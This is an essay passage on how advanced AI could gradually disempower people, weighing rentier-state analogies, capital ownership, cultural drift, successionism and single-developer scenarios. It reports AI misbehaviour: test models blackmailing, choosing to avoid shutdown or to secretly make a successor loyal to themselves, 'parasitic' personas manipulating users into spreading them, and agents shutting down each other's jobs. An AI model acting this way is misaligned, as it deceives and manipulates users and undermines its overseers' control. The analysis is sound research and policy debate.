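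This reply fits the leverage argument well, because oil should free rulers from their people only if the rulers get the money. But Andersen and Ross proposed it after they knew that the longer record did not show the effect, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Their result also concerns whether dictatorships become democracies, so it doesn't show that oil destroys existing democracies. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic avoided this. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

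Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers in such countries spend on welfare when they need it to stay in power. Most Gulf monarchies built their welfare states in response to a credible threat of revolt.

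So Oman is not clear evidence that rulers will be generous to people who have no leverage. Its people had lost most of their leverage as taxpayers, but its ruler still had to worry about rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would restrain a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and use autonomous drones against armed uprisings. They add that a ruler who had bought off the population could always return to repression.

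### How far the comparison with oil carries

In some ways, AI could free rulers from their people more completely than oil does. Oil states still need people to run the wells and guard the rulers. Oil can also run out or lose its value, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia has been trying to do this, and has changed its treatment of women at the same time. AI that could also operate robots would do both jobs, and its owners would not expect it to run out.

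One online commenter rejects the comparison with oil because oil stays valuable whatever its owner does, while an AI developer has to keep spending because competitors are always trying to build something better or cheaper. This is a good objection when developers compete, but it fails if one developer is so far ahead that it can safely stop investing, so the comparison fits a monopoly better than a race.

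It also matters who collects the income. If a country buys its AI from a foreign company, its government could lose the taxes that its workers used to pay without gaining any of the profits from AI. Such a country would resemble the oil producers before the 1970s, except that its government would have fewer productive citizens to rely on.

No oil state has ever ruled the world, so none shows how a government without rivals would behave. Foreign rivalry doesn't guarantee that a government will treat its people well, since oil-rich Equatorial Guinea has neighbours and its people stayed poor. The danger from AI may be greater than these cases suggest, because every oil state still needed human soldiers and officials.

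### Rivalry as a reason to value people

If rulers had reason to educate people and let them vote only because they feared other states, an end to rivalry could harm people as well as protect them. Wiblin's summary attributes to Duvenaud the view that democracy came from competitive pressure rather than moral enlightenment, because schooling and voting rights made a country stronger and richer than its rivals. In the interview itself, Wiblin made this point, and Duvenaud added that once AI does the work, countries that let people have a meaningful say in government will probably be at a disadvantage.

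Allan Dafoe's account of technology points to the same reversal. In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe apply it to how states organise themselves. They argue that competition under anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states, forces states to adopt whatever is effective, whether or not it is good for people. Both mass schooling and conscription spread under this pressure. When factories and armies needed large numbers of healthy, literate and willing people, competition rewarded governments that looked after them. If AI makes such people unnecessary, the same competition will reward governments that spend their money elsewhere.

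Historians and political scientists disagree about how much rivalry between states contributed to the rise of schools and votes. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions Tilly's idea that competition between states made rulers extract more resources to pay for wars. Its analysis suggests that rulers try to maximise their resources whatever the level of outside competition, and that competition speeds up centralisation only where they already have reasons to rule directly. If so, a ruler with no enemies might still have wanted productive taxpayers. Rivalry would then have mattered less than Duvenaud and Wiblin suppose, and ending it would remove less of people's protection.

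Which of these results dominates depends partly on when rivalry ends. If it ended while rulers still needed skilled workers, people would lose a force that was helping them, though rulers would still want the tax revenue. If it ended after AI had replaced most workers, people would have little of that help left to lose, and they would gain because their government could afford to support them. In either case, the end of rivalry would not itself make rulers want to support people.

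### Protection by law and goodwill

A constitution can protect people who have no other power, but only if someone enforces it. Today judges, officials, soldiers and voters do that, and AI might replace or weaken many of them. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that helped them organise an effective protest. Governments would probably keep fully obedient AI systems for themselves and leave everyone else with restricted versions.

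Rivalry makes legal protection harder to maintain. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise that humans will stay in charge, then break the promise because other countries are automating. Governments also tend not to ask voters about decisions they think are too important, and no country that Duvenaud knows of held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. Without rivals, voters could at least hold politicians to their promises, because politicians could not claim that national survival required breaking them. The Norwegian case gives some reason for hope, but Norway already had strong institutions when the oil money arrived, and Norwegians ran them.

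Rulers might also look after people because they want to. The essay *By Default Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* estimates how little goodwill this could take. If American billionaires gave away 1% of their wealth, that wealth would have to double 16 times, growing about 65,000-fold, before the gift could provide the equivalent of $500,000 to every person on Earth. This would take only a few years if AI made the economy double every few months. The essay therefore treats material poverty as a smaller danger than the loss of influence.

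Goodwill protects people better when it comes from someone who can make commitments that bind everyone. Duvenaud compares people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government could decide to keep the jungle as a reserve. If the city instead grows house by house, someone living beside the jungle will eventually want the land. In this respect a world without rival firms and states is safer, provided that its ruler cares about people.

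But if people's wages disappear and the government pays them instead, it gains power over them because it can threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because an attempt to repair the economy makes people depend more on the state. People who own something that produces an income would be in a stronger position.

### Would people keep their wealth?

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that human ownership could last. Once AI does all work, including starting companies, nobody can get rich by working. If everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone also earns the same rate of return, so each person's share of total wealth stays about the same. Since humans own nearly everything today, they would continue to do so.

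Beren Millidge disputes this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), explaining why the landed aristocracy, which Duvenaud also cites as a warning, missed out on industrial wealth. Factories, canals and railways were new kinds of capital that grew much faster than farmland. Landowners could in theory have invested in everything, but most of the growth went to new firms, which often started with a small loan and expanded by reinvesting their profits. Ordinary investors face a similar problem now. In 2025 Duvenaud pointed out that most people had no direct way to buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, whereas the sultan of Oman could. *Capital in the 22nd Century* makes a similar point about xAI.

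Millidge's most important argument about a world without rivalry is that even owners who acted as a monopoly would gradually lose wealth. A landlord who knew how much wheat a field produced could set the rent to take almost everything the tenant did not need to live on. The same landlord had no idea how much a factory would earn on that field, so the rent left most of the profit to the industrialist. Owners who finance AI-run businesses that they don't understand would have the same difficulty, because even with a monopoly over capital they would not know what each business was worth.

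If original owners lose 1% of their share each time the economy renews itself, they hold half of all wealth after 69 rounds. If they lose 10%, they hold less than half after seven. Faster growth shortens each round. Millidge thinks people could still become much richer in absolute terms, and expects their political power on Earth to last longer than their economic power. Managers know far more about a company than its investors do, so people might lose practical control before they lose their shares.

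The critic who favoured handing decisions to aligned AI replies that wealth can pass to AI only if AI can own things. If AI systems earn no wages, everything they produce goes to the people who own the capital. If they earn wages, developers can make so many copies of them that competition for work pushes wages down to what it costs to run them. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people. The critic also sees no reason rivalry would force owners to let AI keep the profits, because a person can let an AI system run a business unsupervised and still own all of it.

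The industrialists had a legal right to own property. If AI systems had no such right, wealth that one group lost would go to another, such as founders or managers. That would concentrate power among some people rather than disempower everyone. Millidge accepts part of this point, since there is little direct economic reason to build AI that pursues its own long-term goals, but expects such systems to appear through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy. Duvenaud and Wiblin add a political route, in which the most productive and persuasive beings in society eventually win legal rights. None of these routes requires rivalry between firms or states, although rivalry could speed up the increase in autonomy.

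A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* questioned the comparison with the aristocracy because aristocrats did not share a single interest. They could not have united to stop the Industrial Revolution, and the owners of AI might be just as divided. The commenter was also less troubled than Millidge by a peaceful transfer of wealth to AI systems, if those systems deserve a future as human children do.

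Whether a leak leads to disempowerment depends a great deal on taxes. Suppose people begin with all the wealth and lose 5% of their share to AI systems each year. After 50 years, they hold less than 8% of the wealth. If a tax also returns 5% of the AI systems' share to people each year, the human share settles at half, and with a 10% tax it settles at two thirds. A leak that seems to disempower people in Millidge's argument becomes manageable if a government collects the tax every year, but that government would be serving people whose labour it no longer needs.

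The tax would also have to reach the owners who gained most. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that if AI does all the work, a highly progressive worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich become unusually generous. Rival states would find this hard, because each could attract capital by taxing it less. Under a single ruler or a reliable treaty, owners would have fewer places to move their money.

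So that people don't depend on the state's generosity every year, the critic proposes that a government tax AI companies once to give everyone some capital, require people to keep it invested, and let them spend only the returns. To cut people off, a later government would have to take property they already held, which is harder to do quietly than letting a benefit shrink. The scheme would have to start early, while voters can still strike, because most people today own too little to live on the returns.

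## Would culture drift away from human interests without rivalry among firms and states?

People with a secure income from capital could still lose influence if their culture changed so that they no longer wanted to use it. They might spend the money on things that isolate them, or come to believe that AI deserves the future more than they do. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to cover beliefs, practices, values, art and media, and argue that it could stop serving people, as the economy and the state could.

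### How beliefs and practices compete

Researchers who study cultural evolution treat a culture as a population of variants, such as recipes, slogans, marriage customs and religious doctrines. People copy some variants more than others, so some become common and others disappear. Natural selection can therefore act on culture, as it can on the AI systems that Hendrycks describes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, Darwin applied natural selection to language.

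Some cultural variants spread because they help the people who adopt them, as a good farming technique does. Others spread by exploiting a weakness or pressuring people to take part. Kulveit and colleagues compare the first kind to mutually beneficial partners in biology and the second to parasites.

Songs and rumours would still compete for people's attention if firms merged or states signed treaties. If every media company in the world merged into one, that company would have more say over which songs and rumours reached people, but it could not make them all equally catchy.

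It is hard to say when a culture has moved away from human interests, because culture shapes what people want. Most people in history would have found the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom strange or wrong. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but think we can still compare how well people live under different cultures.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Until recently, every cultural variant depended on people to keep it going. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, could grow only by converting outsiders or taking in children, and they have almost died out. An ideology that killed its followers would run short of them sooner. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence limited how much harm a culture could do.

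AI could remove the limit, because it can create ideas, pass them on and choose which ones to pass on. Cultural variants might then succeed because AI systems understand and transmit them easily, regardless of their effect on people. AI could also test new variants much faster than people can, leaving societies less time to recognise a harmful one and develop resistance to it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful belief has 1,000 followers. Each year, every 100 followers convert 10 new people, while 15 of the 100 leave or die. The number of followers falls by 5% a year, to about 360 after 20 years. If AI accounts also convert 100 people a year, however many followers there are, the belief no longer dies out, even though it is as harmful as before. The number of followers grows towards 2,000, at which point 300 people join and 300 leave or die each year.

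Books already preserve ideas that no living person believes, but unlike an AI, a book can't look for new readers or change its message to suit each one.

### Sydney and later personas

In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes behaved like a character called Sydney, which was moody, defensive about its identity and occasionally hostile. People posted their conversations online and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney became part of the text that developers used to train later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, including Llama 3.1, behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. They see Sydney as an early example of a cultural pattern that survives because machines reproduce it easily. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent such behaviour.

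The Sydney case doesn't prove that the published conversations caused the later behaviour, since science fiction already contained plenty of unstable computers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They trained four small language models from scratch and varied only the training material about AI. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with two actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue its own aims in some other way. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

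| Material about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices on questions that the added documents covered | Misaligned choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. After further training to turn the models into helpful assistants, the one given extra bad examples even did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The experiment therefore supports the claim that writing about AI affects later AI, but gives less support to the idea that a bad pattern will keep growing. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones.

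Developers have begun to use this effect deliberately. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers blamed Claude's use of blackmail in tests on internet text portraying AI as evil. Anthropic also found that training on fictional stories about admirable AIs improved its models' behaviour.

Users help some newer patterns spread. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described "Spiral Personas", AI characters with a fascination with spirals that persuade users to promote their interests and "awaken" more of them. Lopez considers many cases harmless but most parasitic. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30% of the cases led to a project, such as a website or a manifesto. Some users wrote "spores", descriptions that let them recreate a persona in another company's model, for example from GPT-4o to Claude.

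*Persona Parasitology* points out that such a persona might sincerely favour peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people, because selection depends only on how well the pattern spreads. This selection also doesn't depend on companies competing, since users moved the personas between them.

### Changes in language and opinion

AI also influences people who never meet a strange persona. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", in unscripted podcast conversations, and later extended their *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* to 737,083 hours of audio. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, using the history of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of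 science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than expected.

Use of the word later fell to 15% below the expected level, probably because people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also used it less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson and Galpin, 2025) reports a similar rise in AI-associated words in 22.1 million words of podcast speech, and no clear change in their synonyms.

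Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot they had told to prefer certain words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the players later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its preferred words 58% of the time and the alternatives 23%. Only 15 players had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

Some changes in word choice are harmless, but AI can also affect opinions. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of an AI model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. However, participants chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

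The researchers avoided this problem in a second test, which used 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars and an expert's comments on each. The students' own revisions were small and changed the essays in different ways. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic changed the meaning much more, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, and all three pushed the essays in the same direction. Competition between the three companies therefore did little to preserve variety, and a monopoly might not have reduced it much further.

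Readers can also absorb an AI's opinions without asking it for help with writing. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,004 people. Those who saw an AI summary among their search results moved towards its position on public issues, compared with those who saw none. Newspapers change minds too, but readers have more newspapers to choose from than search engines.

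If people and models learn from each other, errors may become harder to correct. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites research in which models trained on successive generations of AI output became less faithful to the original data. New human language could counter this, but Yakura and colleagues argue that it is no longer independent once people pick up words from machines.

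These effects fall far short of a culture that people can no longer steer. The decline of "delve" shows that people can reject a habit of AI writing within a couple of years once they notice it. They may find it harder to notice that their essays have become more neutral.

### When cultures stop dying

Competition between communities used to be another safeguard. Communities whose customs badly weakened them tended to lose to their neighbours, and the customs often disappeared with them. But competition also spread customs that made groups stronger and their members worse off, as in Assadi's example of farming. A society that raises its children for war might likewise be miserable to live in and still conquer a gentler one.

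The economist Robin Hanson thinks the loss of this safeguard is already doing damage. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), he argues that a healthy culture needs enough variety and strong enough selection to keep up with changes in its surroundings and with its own random changes. He calls a culture's movement away from what helps it survive "cultural drift".

Hanson worries about shared norms, such as when to marry or what earns respect, because individuals can't easily change them alone. Business methods are easier to vary and still improve quickly, but norms improve mainly when whole cultures succeed or fail. Hanson's *Cultural Network Structure* compares this with biology, where more of today's species descend from ancestors in fragmented habitats such as rivers and coral reefs, which suggests that selection between groups matters a lot.

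Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease regularly destroyed the weaker ones. Nation states then absorbed most of these cultures, and the world's elites now share much the same norms. People are richer, healthier and more peaceful, and "cultures hardly ever die anymore". The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

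Hanson sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign of drift, and expects population and innovation to decline. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would eventually take over. Hanson estimates that they double every twenty years, which would multiply their numbers about a thousandfold in two centuries.

If Hanson is right, a world without rivalry is more vulnerable to cultural drift, because nothing outside it would eliminate its bad norms. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he notes that large software systems, legal codes and old firms tend to become rigid. Competition doesn't always prevent this, but it lets newer systems replace old ones, and a world government would have no replacement. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson describes an even more worrying scenario, in which a world government competently pursues bad values.

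But the drift Hanson describes began while firms and states were competing. Peace, wealth and a shared elite culture weakened selection among cultures, and a merger of AI developers wouldn't create any of these. A treaty limiting the use of AI could leave countries free to keep very different customs. It would increase the risk of drift mainly if it prevented wars or grew into a common government with common norms.

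### Objections to Hanson

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with Hanson, calls the forecast of declining innovation the weakest part of the argument. The forecast depends on projecting birth rates one or two centuries ahead and on economic models of how population affects innovation. Charles Jones, who developed one of these models, said its results were not a forecast. The essay quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, who think schools and research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Boyd would worry about a world of 100,000 people but considers 10 billion plenty. Hanson maintains that the best models and data link innovation to population.

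*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replaced liberal societies, selection would be working as it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would disappear with it, just as Romans who liked their culture had reason to resist its replacement by Christian culture. This reply is reasonable, but it means a culture's survival matters because its members value it, and selection wouldn't necessarily preserve the parts they value. Hanson even lists leisure, travel and democracy among the likely products of drift, and many people would be glad to have more of them.

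A culture can also correct itself without collapsing. Smoking became much less common in many rich countries after research, taxes and bans. Kulveit and colleagues include education and public criticism among the ways people deliberately steer culture. Hanson could answer that smoking is easier to give up than a norm that everyone respects.

Hanson suggests that AI workers would increase selection pressure on culture if they were free to develop cultures independently of humans. This might restore the selection whose loss he regrets, but that selection would then favour cultures that suit AI. For anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, this remedy would be as bad as the problem.

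### Would human buyers keep culture on course?

The critic who favoured handing decisions to aligned AI agrees that the need to keep people productive used to limit culture, and that AI could remove this limit, but expects human buyers to set a new one. Even if AI produced nearly all films, news and music, people who still owned most of the wealth would decide what was worth making. Few people would pay for an ideology that called for human extinction. In the example of the harmful belief, somebody would have to keep paying for the AI accounts.

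The critic accepts that some people would fall for manipulative products, as some already do on TikTok. These people would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy people with better habits who did well. This process doesn't need rivalry between firms or states, so it could also work under a monopoly or a treaty.

However, the reply depends on who owns the wealth, because if a few people owned nearly everything, culture would follow their tastes. It also depends on people seeing the harm. Someone who spends every evening with an AI companion may look content, and in the study of Claude conversations, users who had adopted false beliefs rated those conversations above average. If almost everyone used similar assistants, people would also have few different lives to compare with their own. The critic doesn't consider the reply conclusive and thinks very anti-human cultures could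 develop if people had already lost their wealth and legal protection.

### Learning to welcome replacement

In the critic's own best case for the other side, people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, which is also how they might come to accept such a loss. In that scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, as do several groups of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt the AI for customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they divert some of their effort to worthless aims of their own, though each owner still gains by using them.

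People come to think it reasonable for an AI to pursue its own preferences some of the time, and believe that humans have no right to judge those preferences. Some people stop caring what happens twenty years from now. More careful people use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the wealth shrinks. In the end, AI systems spend more than 99% of what they produce on their own aims, and many people deny that anything has gone wrong.

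Some people in this scenario become "successionists", who believe that AI should inherit the world from humanity. Jan Kulveit explains in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) why this belief might spread. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but want to think of themselves as good. They can relieve this tension by believing that AI systems are humanity's children, or that replacement is the next step in evolution. The same beliefs may comfort people who are sad about becoming obsolete.

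AI systems can spread these beliefs too. Kulveit expects the most successful personas in unmoderated settings to be those that claim to be conscious and form emotional bonds with users. Companies discourage such personas because they want assistants that seem harmless and content.

Kulveit says he considers successionism false and dangerous, but this explanation of its spread doesn't show that he is right. Comfort might also explain why people believe humans must stay in charge. The critic thinks welcoming AI successors could be good if they were well aligned.

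Removing rival firms and states would weaken some steps of the critic's story much more than others.

| Step in the story | Without rival firms or states |
|---|---|
| Individuals use AI to get ahead of other people | Continues |
| People adopt beliefs that justify what they do | Continues |
| Companies sell assistants that flatter people and hide bad news | Weakens, though a monopolist may still want to please users |
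| Governments promote beliefs that justify rapid use of AI | Weakens, because they can't appeal to foreign competition |
| Careful people own a shrinking share of the wealth | May continue, but a government could slow it without fear of falling behind |
| Leaders see the danger but can't agree to stop | Largely disappears |

The critic still thinks this outcome is unlikely, because radical cultural change often happens as older generations die, and they don't expect that to happen here. The story also relies on somewhat misaligned AI, because the owners of a loyal AI could compete freely and still keep the proceeds.

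Rivalry also gives successionists one of their most useful arguments. According to an essay Kulveit quotes, people can only choose between hastening the AI revolution themselves and waiting for others to start it. Without rivals, successionists would have to persuade people that the revolution was worth having.

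## What would a single dominant AI developer change?

If one company or state project led AI development by so much that no rival constrained it, successionists would find it harder to make their case. So would the managers and ministers who defend each handover of decisions to AI by pointing to a competitor. Even without that excuse, some of them would still want to hand over the decisions.

### How far away is this world?

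In October 2026 at least three developers were almost level. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one index. On that index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, places Meta's Muse Wonder at the frontier with them. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), five points above the October leaders, but Google's best score had risen nine points between early September and mid-October.

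A dominant developer would also have to stay well ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap seems wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for October, though some of the scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. None of these comparisons covers models that developers have not released, so the real leads may be longer.

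A lead of a few months doesn't make a developer dominant, because customers it treats badly can switch to a slightly older system. *Patience* argues that open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge even if few customers use them. A short lead would matter more if AI greatly accelerated AI research. At ten times the present pace, three months of research would produce as much progress as two and a half years does now.

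Other events could leave one developer in front. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those in the railway industry could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A government could also merge the developers on its territory. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so a merged American developer would control most of the hardware.

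Duvenaud suggested another route on 80,000 Hours. He thinks the most likely course is a period of gradual disempowerment, during which armies automate and people lose touch with the state, followed by a coup or some "weird quasi-cartel government" that takes over quickly. By then, most people would have little leverage against the single power.

### From leading developer to singleton

*What is a singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain. A company with the best product has much less power, and one that rents its models to rival armies has neither ability.

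A singleton doesn't have to be a tyrant, and Bostrom (1998) explained in an email to a discussion list that it could contain many independent minds, including human ones. The concept had more to do with avoiding waste on a global scale. Robin Hanson had described a Darwinian race to colonise space, which would be incompatible with a singleton because the competitors would use up resources that a single agency would have saved. But Bostrom added that the concept leaves open what the efficiency is for, so a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

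Bostrom has also proposed global coordination as a remedy for something close to gradual disempowerment. *The future of human evolution* (2004) explores futures in which unrestrained evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisations but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only possible remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes the "fitness function" of future intelligent life, which is whatever determines which beings multiply and which die out. For example, if beings that enjoy music were losing to beings that only work, a global authority could tax the beings that only work or subsidise the music lovers until enjoying music was no longer a handicap.

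On this account, selection continues under a singleton, but towards a result that somebody chose. Duvenaud's remarks about basic income on 80,000 Hours show how hard it is to choose well. Once a government pays people to exist, its rule about who deserves the payment becomes the new fitness function, and natural selection favours whatever traits the rule rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government divides a fixed budget equally among its citizens. One group makes up 1% of them and doubles every 25 years, while the rest of the population stays the same size. After 250 years the group is 91% of the population, and each person receives about an eleventh of the original payment. This happens without a rival state and without anyone intending it. Duvenaud and Wiblin both conclude that such a scheme would need limits on reproduction, which people might resent more than they resented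 competition.

### Would a monopolist slow down?

Monopoly would help preserve human control mainly because a monopolist can afford to keep humans in charge. Suppose a firm in a crowded market has revenue of $100 million a year and spends $95 million. If keeping humans in charge costs another $10 million, the firm loses $5 million a year until it closes. A monopolist with the same revenue might spend only $60 million, so the extra $10 million would reduce its profit from $40 million to $30 million, and it would survive.

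However, the monopoly's owners would still make $10 million more every year if they handed control to AI. In a competitive market, firms have reason to do this both to survive and to satisfy their owners' greed, and a monopoly removes only the threat to survival. Shareholders who would accept $30 million this year may have successors who don't see what they gain by forgoing the other $10 million.

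A monopolist might also feel less urgency. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow pointed out that an invention is worth less to a monopolist than to a newcomer, because it partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Suppose a better AI system would bring its owner $150 million a year. A newcomer with no profits would gain the full $150 million, but a monopolist already earning $100 million would gain only $50 million. This "replacement effect" applies to a developer with an unassailable lead, but not to one that is only a few months ahead. If a monopolist expects a newcomer to build the system first, it stands to lose its existing profits as well, so it has a strong reason to hurry.

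John Hicks gave a simpler reason in 1935, when he wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Managers whose jobs are safe may not bother to reorganise the company. This slows the handover to AI as long as delegating means redesigning the work, retraining staff and dealing with complaints. But AI is becoming easier to use, and once letting the system decide takes less effort than deciding oneself, a manager who wants a quiet life will delegate. The officers in Spain did much the same when they kept the computer's risk score because they were busy and it was already on the form.

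*How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) argues from history that centralised systems explore less. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik and put Gagarin into space, but fell behind in computing, where its centrally controlled technology city of Zelenograd could not match Silicon Valley's many independent experiments. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes. Japan stalled when the most important innovation moved to software. In the United States, antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T opened markets to new firms.

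Frey worries about lost productivity, but anyone worried about disempowerment might welcome a slower pace because it gives people time to adapt. A monopoly would not necessarily slow the spread of AI, however. In Frey's account, centralised systems did badly at breakthroughs and well at standardised, predictable work, and installing an existing AI system in every ministry and warehouse is mostly predictable work. A monopoly could therefore be slow to invent the next system and quick to spread the current one. It is also unclear whether the history applies to a company whose researchers are mostly AI, because one owner could order thousands of copies to try different ideas.

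A secure developer would benefit most from having more time for safety research. In the two-company race described earlier, the careful company won with a trustworthy AI only one time in six. Without a rival, it would have a one in two chance of building a trustworthy AI after a month of safety work. If it could keep trying, with the same chance of success each month, its chance would rise to seven in eight after three months. No competitor would overtake it during the delay, although investors might penalize it for making them wait for returns.

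### One system for everyone

If there were only one AI developer, whoever edited its "constitution", the document stating how its models should behave, would change the default answer for the whole world. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people used to fight over Wikipedia to set the accepted account of a controversy, and that controlling how ChatGPT frames the issue now has much the same effect. He considers these constitutions a front in cultural battles.

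Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Qureshi why people couldn't simply stop asking AI. She expects events and information to move too fast for anyone to keep up without AI to select what deserves attention. If the AI were obviously unreliable, people might refuse to use it and be better off. She worries more about systems that are good enough to rely on but slightly biased. She also thinks the public matters less here than small groups, such as journalists and Supreme Court justices, whose job is to notice when somebody has too much power.

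A monopoly might develop AI more slowly, which would weaken Hadshar's reason for relying on AI filters. But people could no longer check one developer's system against another's. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so asking it repeatedly would not replace that check.

A single developer could correct a fault everywhere at once, such as an assistant's tendency to flatter its users. It could also write conditions into every licence, such as requiring a person to approve each dismissal or arrest. A developer with many competitors would lose customers by insisting on this. No regulator today has such direct control over how organisations make decisions.

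Users could still fall back on a model they had already downloaded, since nobody can recall a model from millions of people. At the end of 2026 that fallback is only three months old. After ten years of monopoly it would be ten years old, and people would be using it to check a system that had improved the whole time.

### The competition that a monopoly leaves in place

Suppose the dominant developer sells its AI to every supermarket chain. The chains still compete with each other. A chain that requires managers to approve each price change will react more slowly than one that doesn't, just as it would if ten developers were selling AI. The developer may also encourage its customers to delegate to its AI, because it earns more when they use it more. Whether competition among customers leads them to hand decisions over to AI would depend on the licence terms, and therefore on what the developer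 wanted.

States that buy the same AI have a similar problem with weapons. If the developer were independent of all of them, it could refuse to supply systems that fire without human approval. But it would have offices, staff and data centres in at least one of those states, and that government could send soldiers to force it to comply. The developer would need military power of its own to stay neutral, and that would make it something like a state.

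Officials and employees would still compete for promotion inside the dominant project. A department head who lets AI handle routine approvals will seem to get more done than a colleague who reads them all. Hadshar describes a harsher version, in which companies replace employees with AI systems that are intensely loyal to a few people at the top, while internal factions struggle for control. Her account doesn't depend on the organisation having outside rivals, although she expects it to have some.

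Organisations can also deteriorate without anyone gaining from it. On 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gives the example of companies becoming more bureaucratic as they age, even though everyone involved has seen it happen before and nobody finds it mysterious. A monopoly, like Hanson's world government, would have no younger competitor to replace it.

AI systems inside the monopoly might also compete with each other. A dominant developer would run millions of copies and many specialised versions, and would give more computing power to those that seemed to do well. Paliskara and colleagues saw a small example when agents sharing a budget shut down each other's jobs. One online commenter fears that this kind of selection works slowly in every system, and that wherever the designers have left something undetermined, the parts that seek power tend to gain ground until they dominate the whole. By this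 reasoning, an AI that was loyal when installed could gradually become disloyal through thousands of small changes that nobody ordered.

The commenter also says that a property would not drift if it had an exact definition that something kept enforcing, or if a stronger system checked it. A single developer could run such checks more easily than a company in a race, and could test every new version against the original instructions. But "this system serves its owners' interests" has no exact definition, unlike a property such as "this program never writes to that file". The idea is still a conjecture about very large collections of agents, and nobody has run one for long enough to test it.

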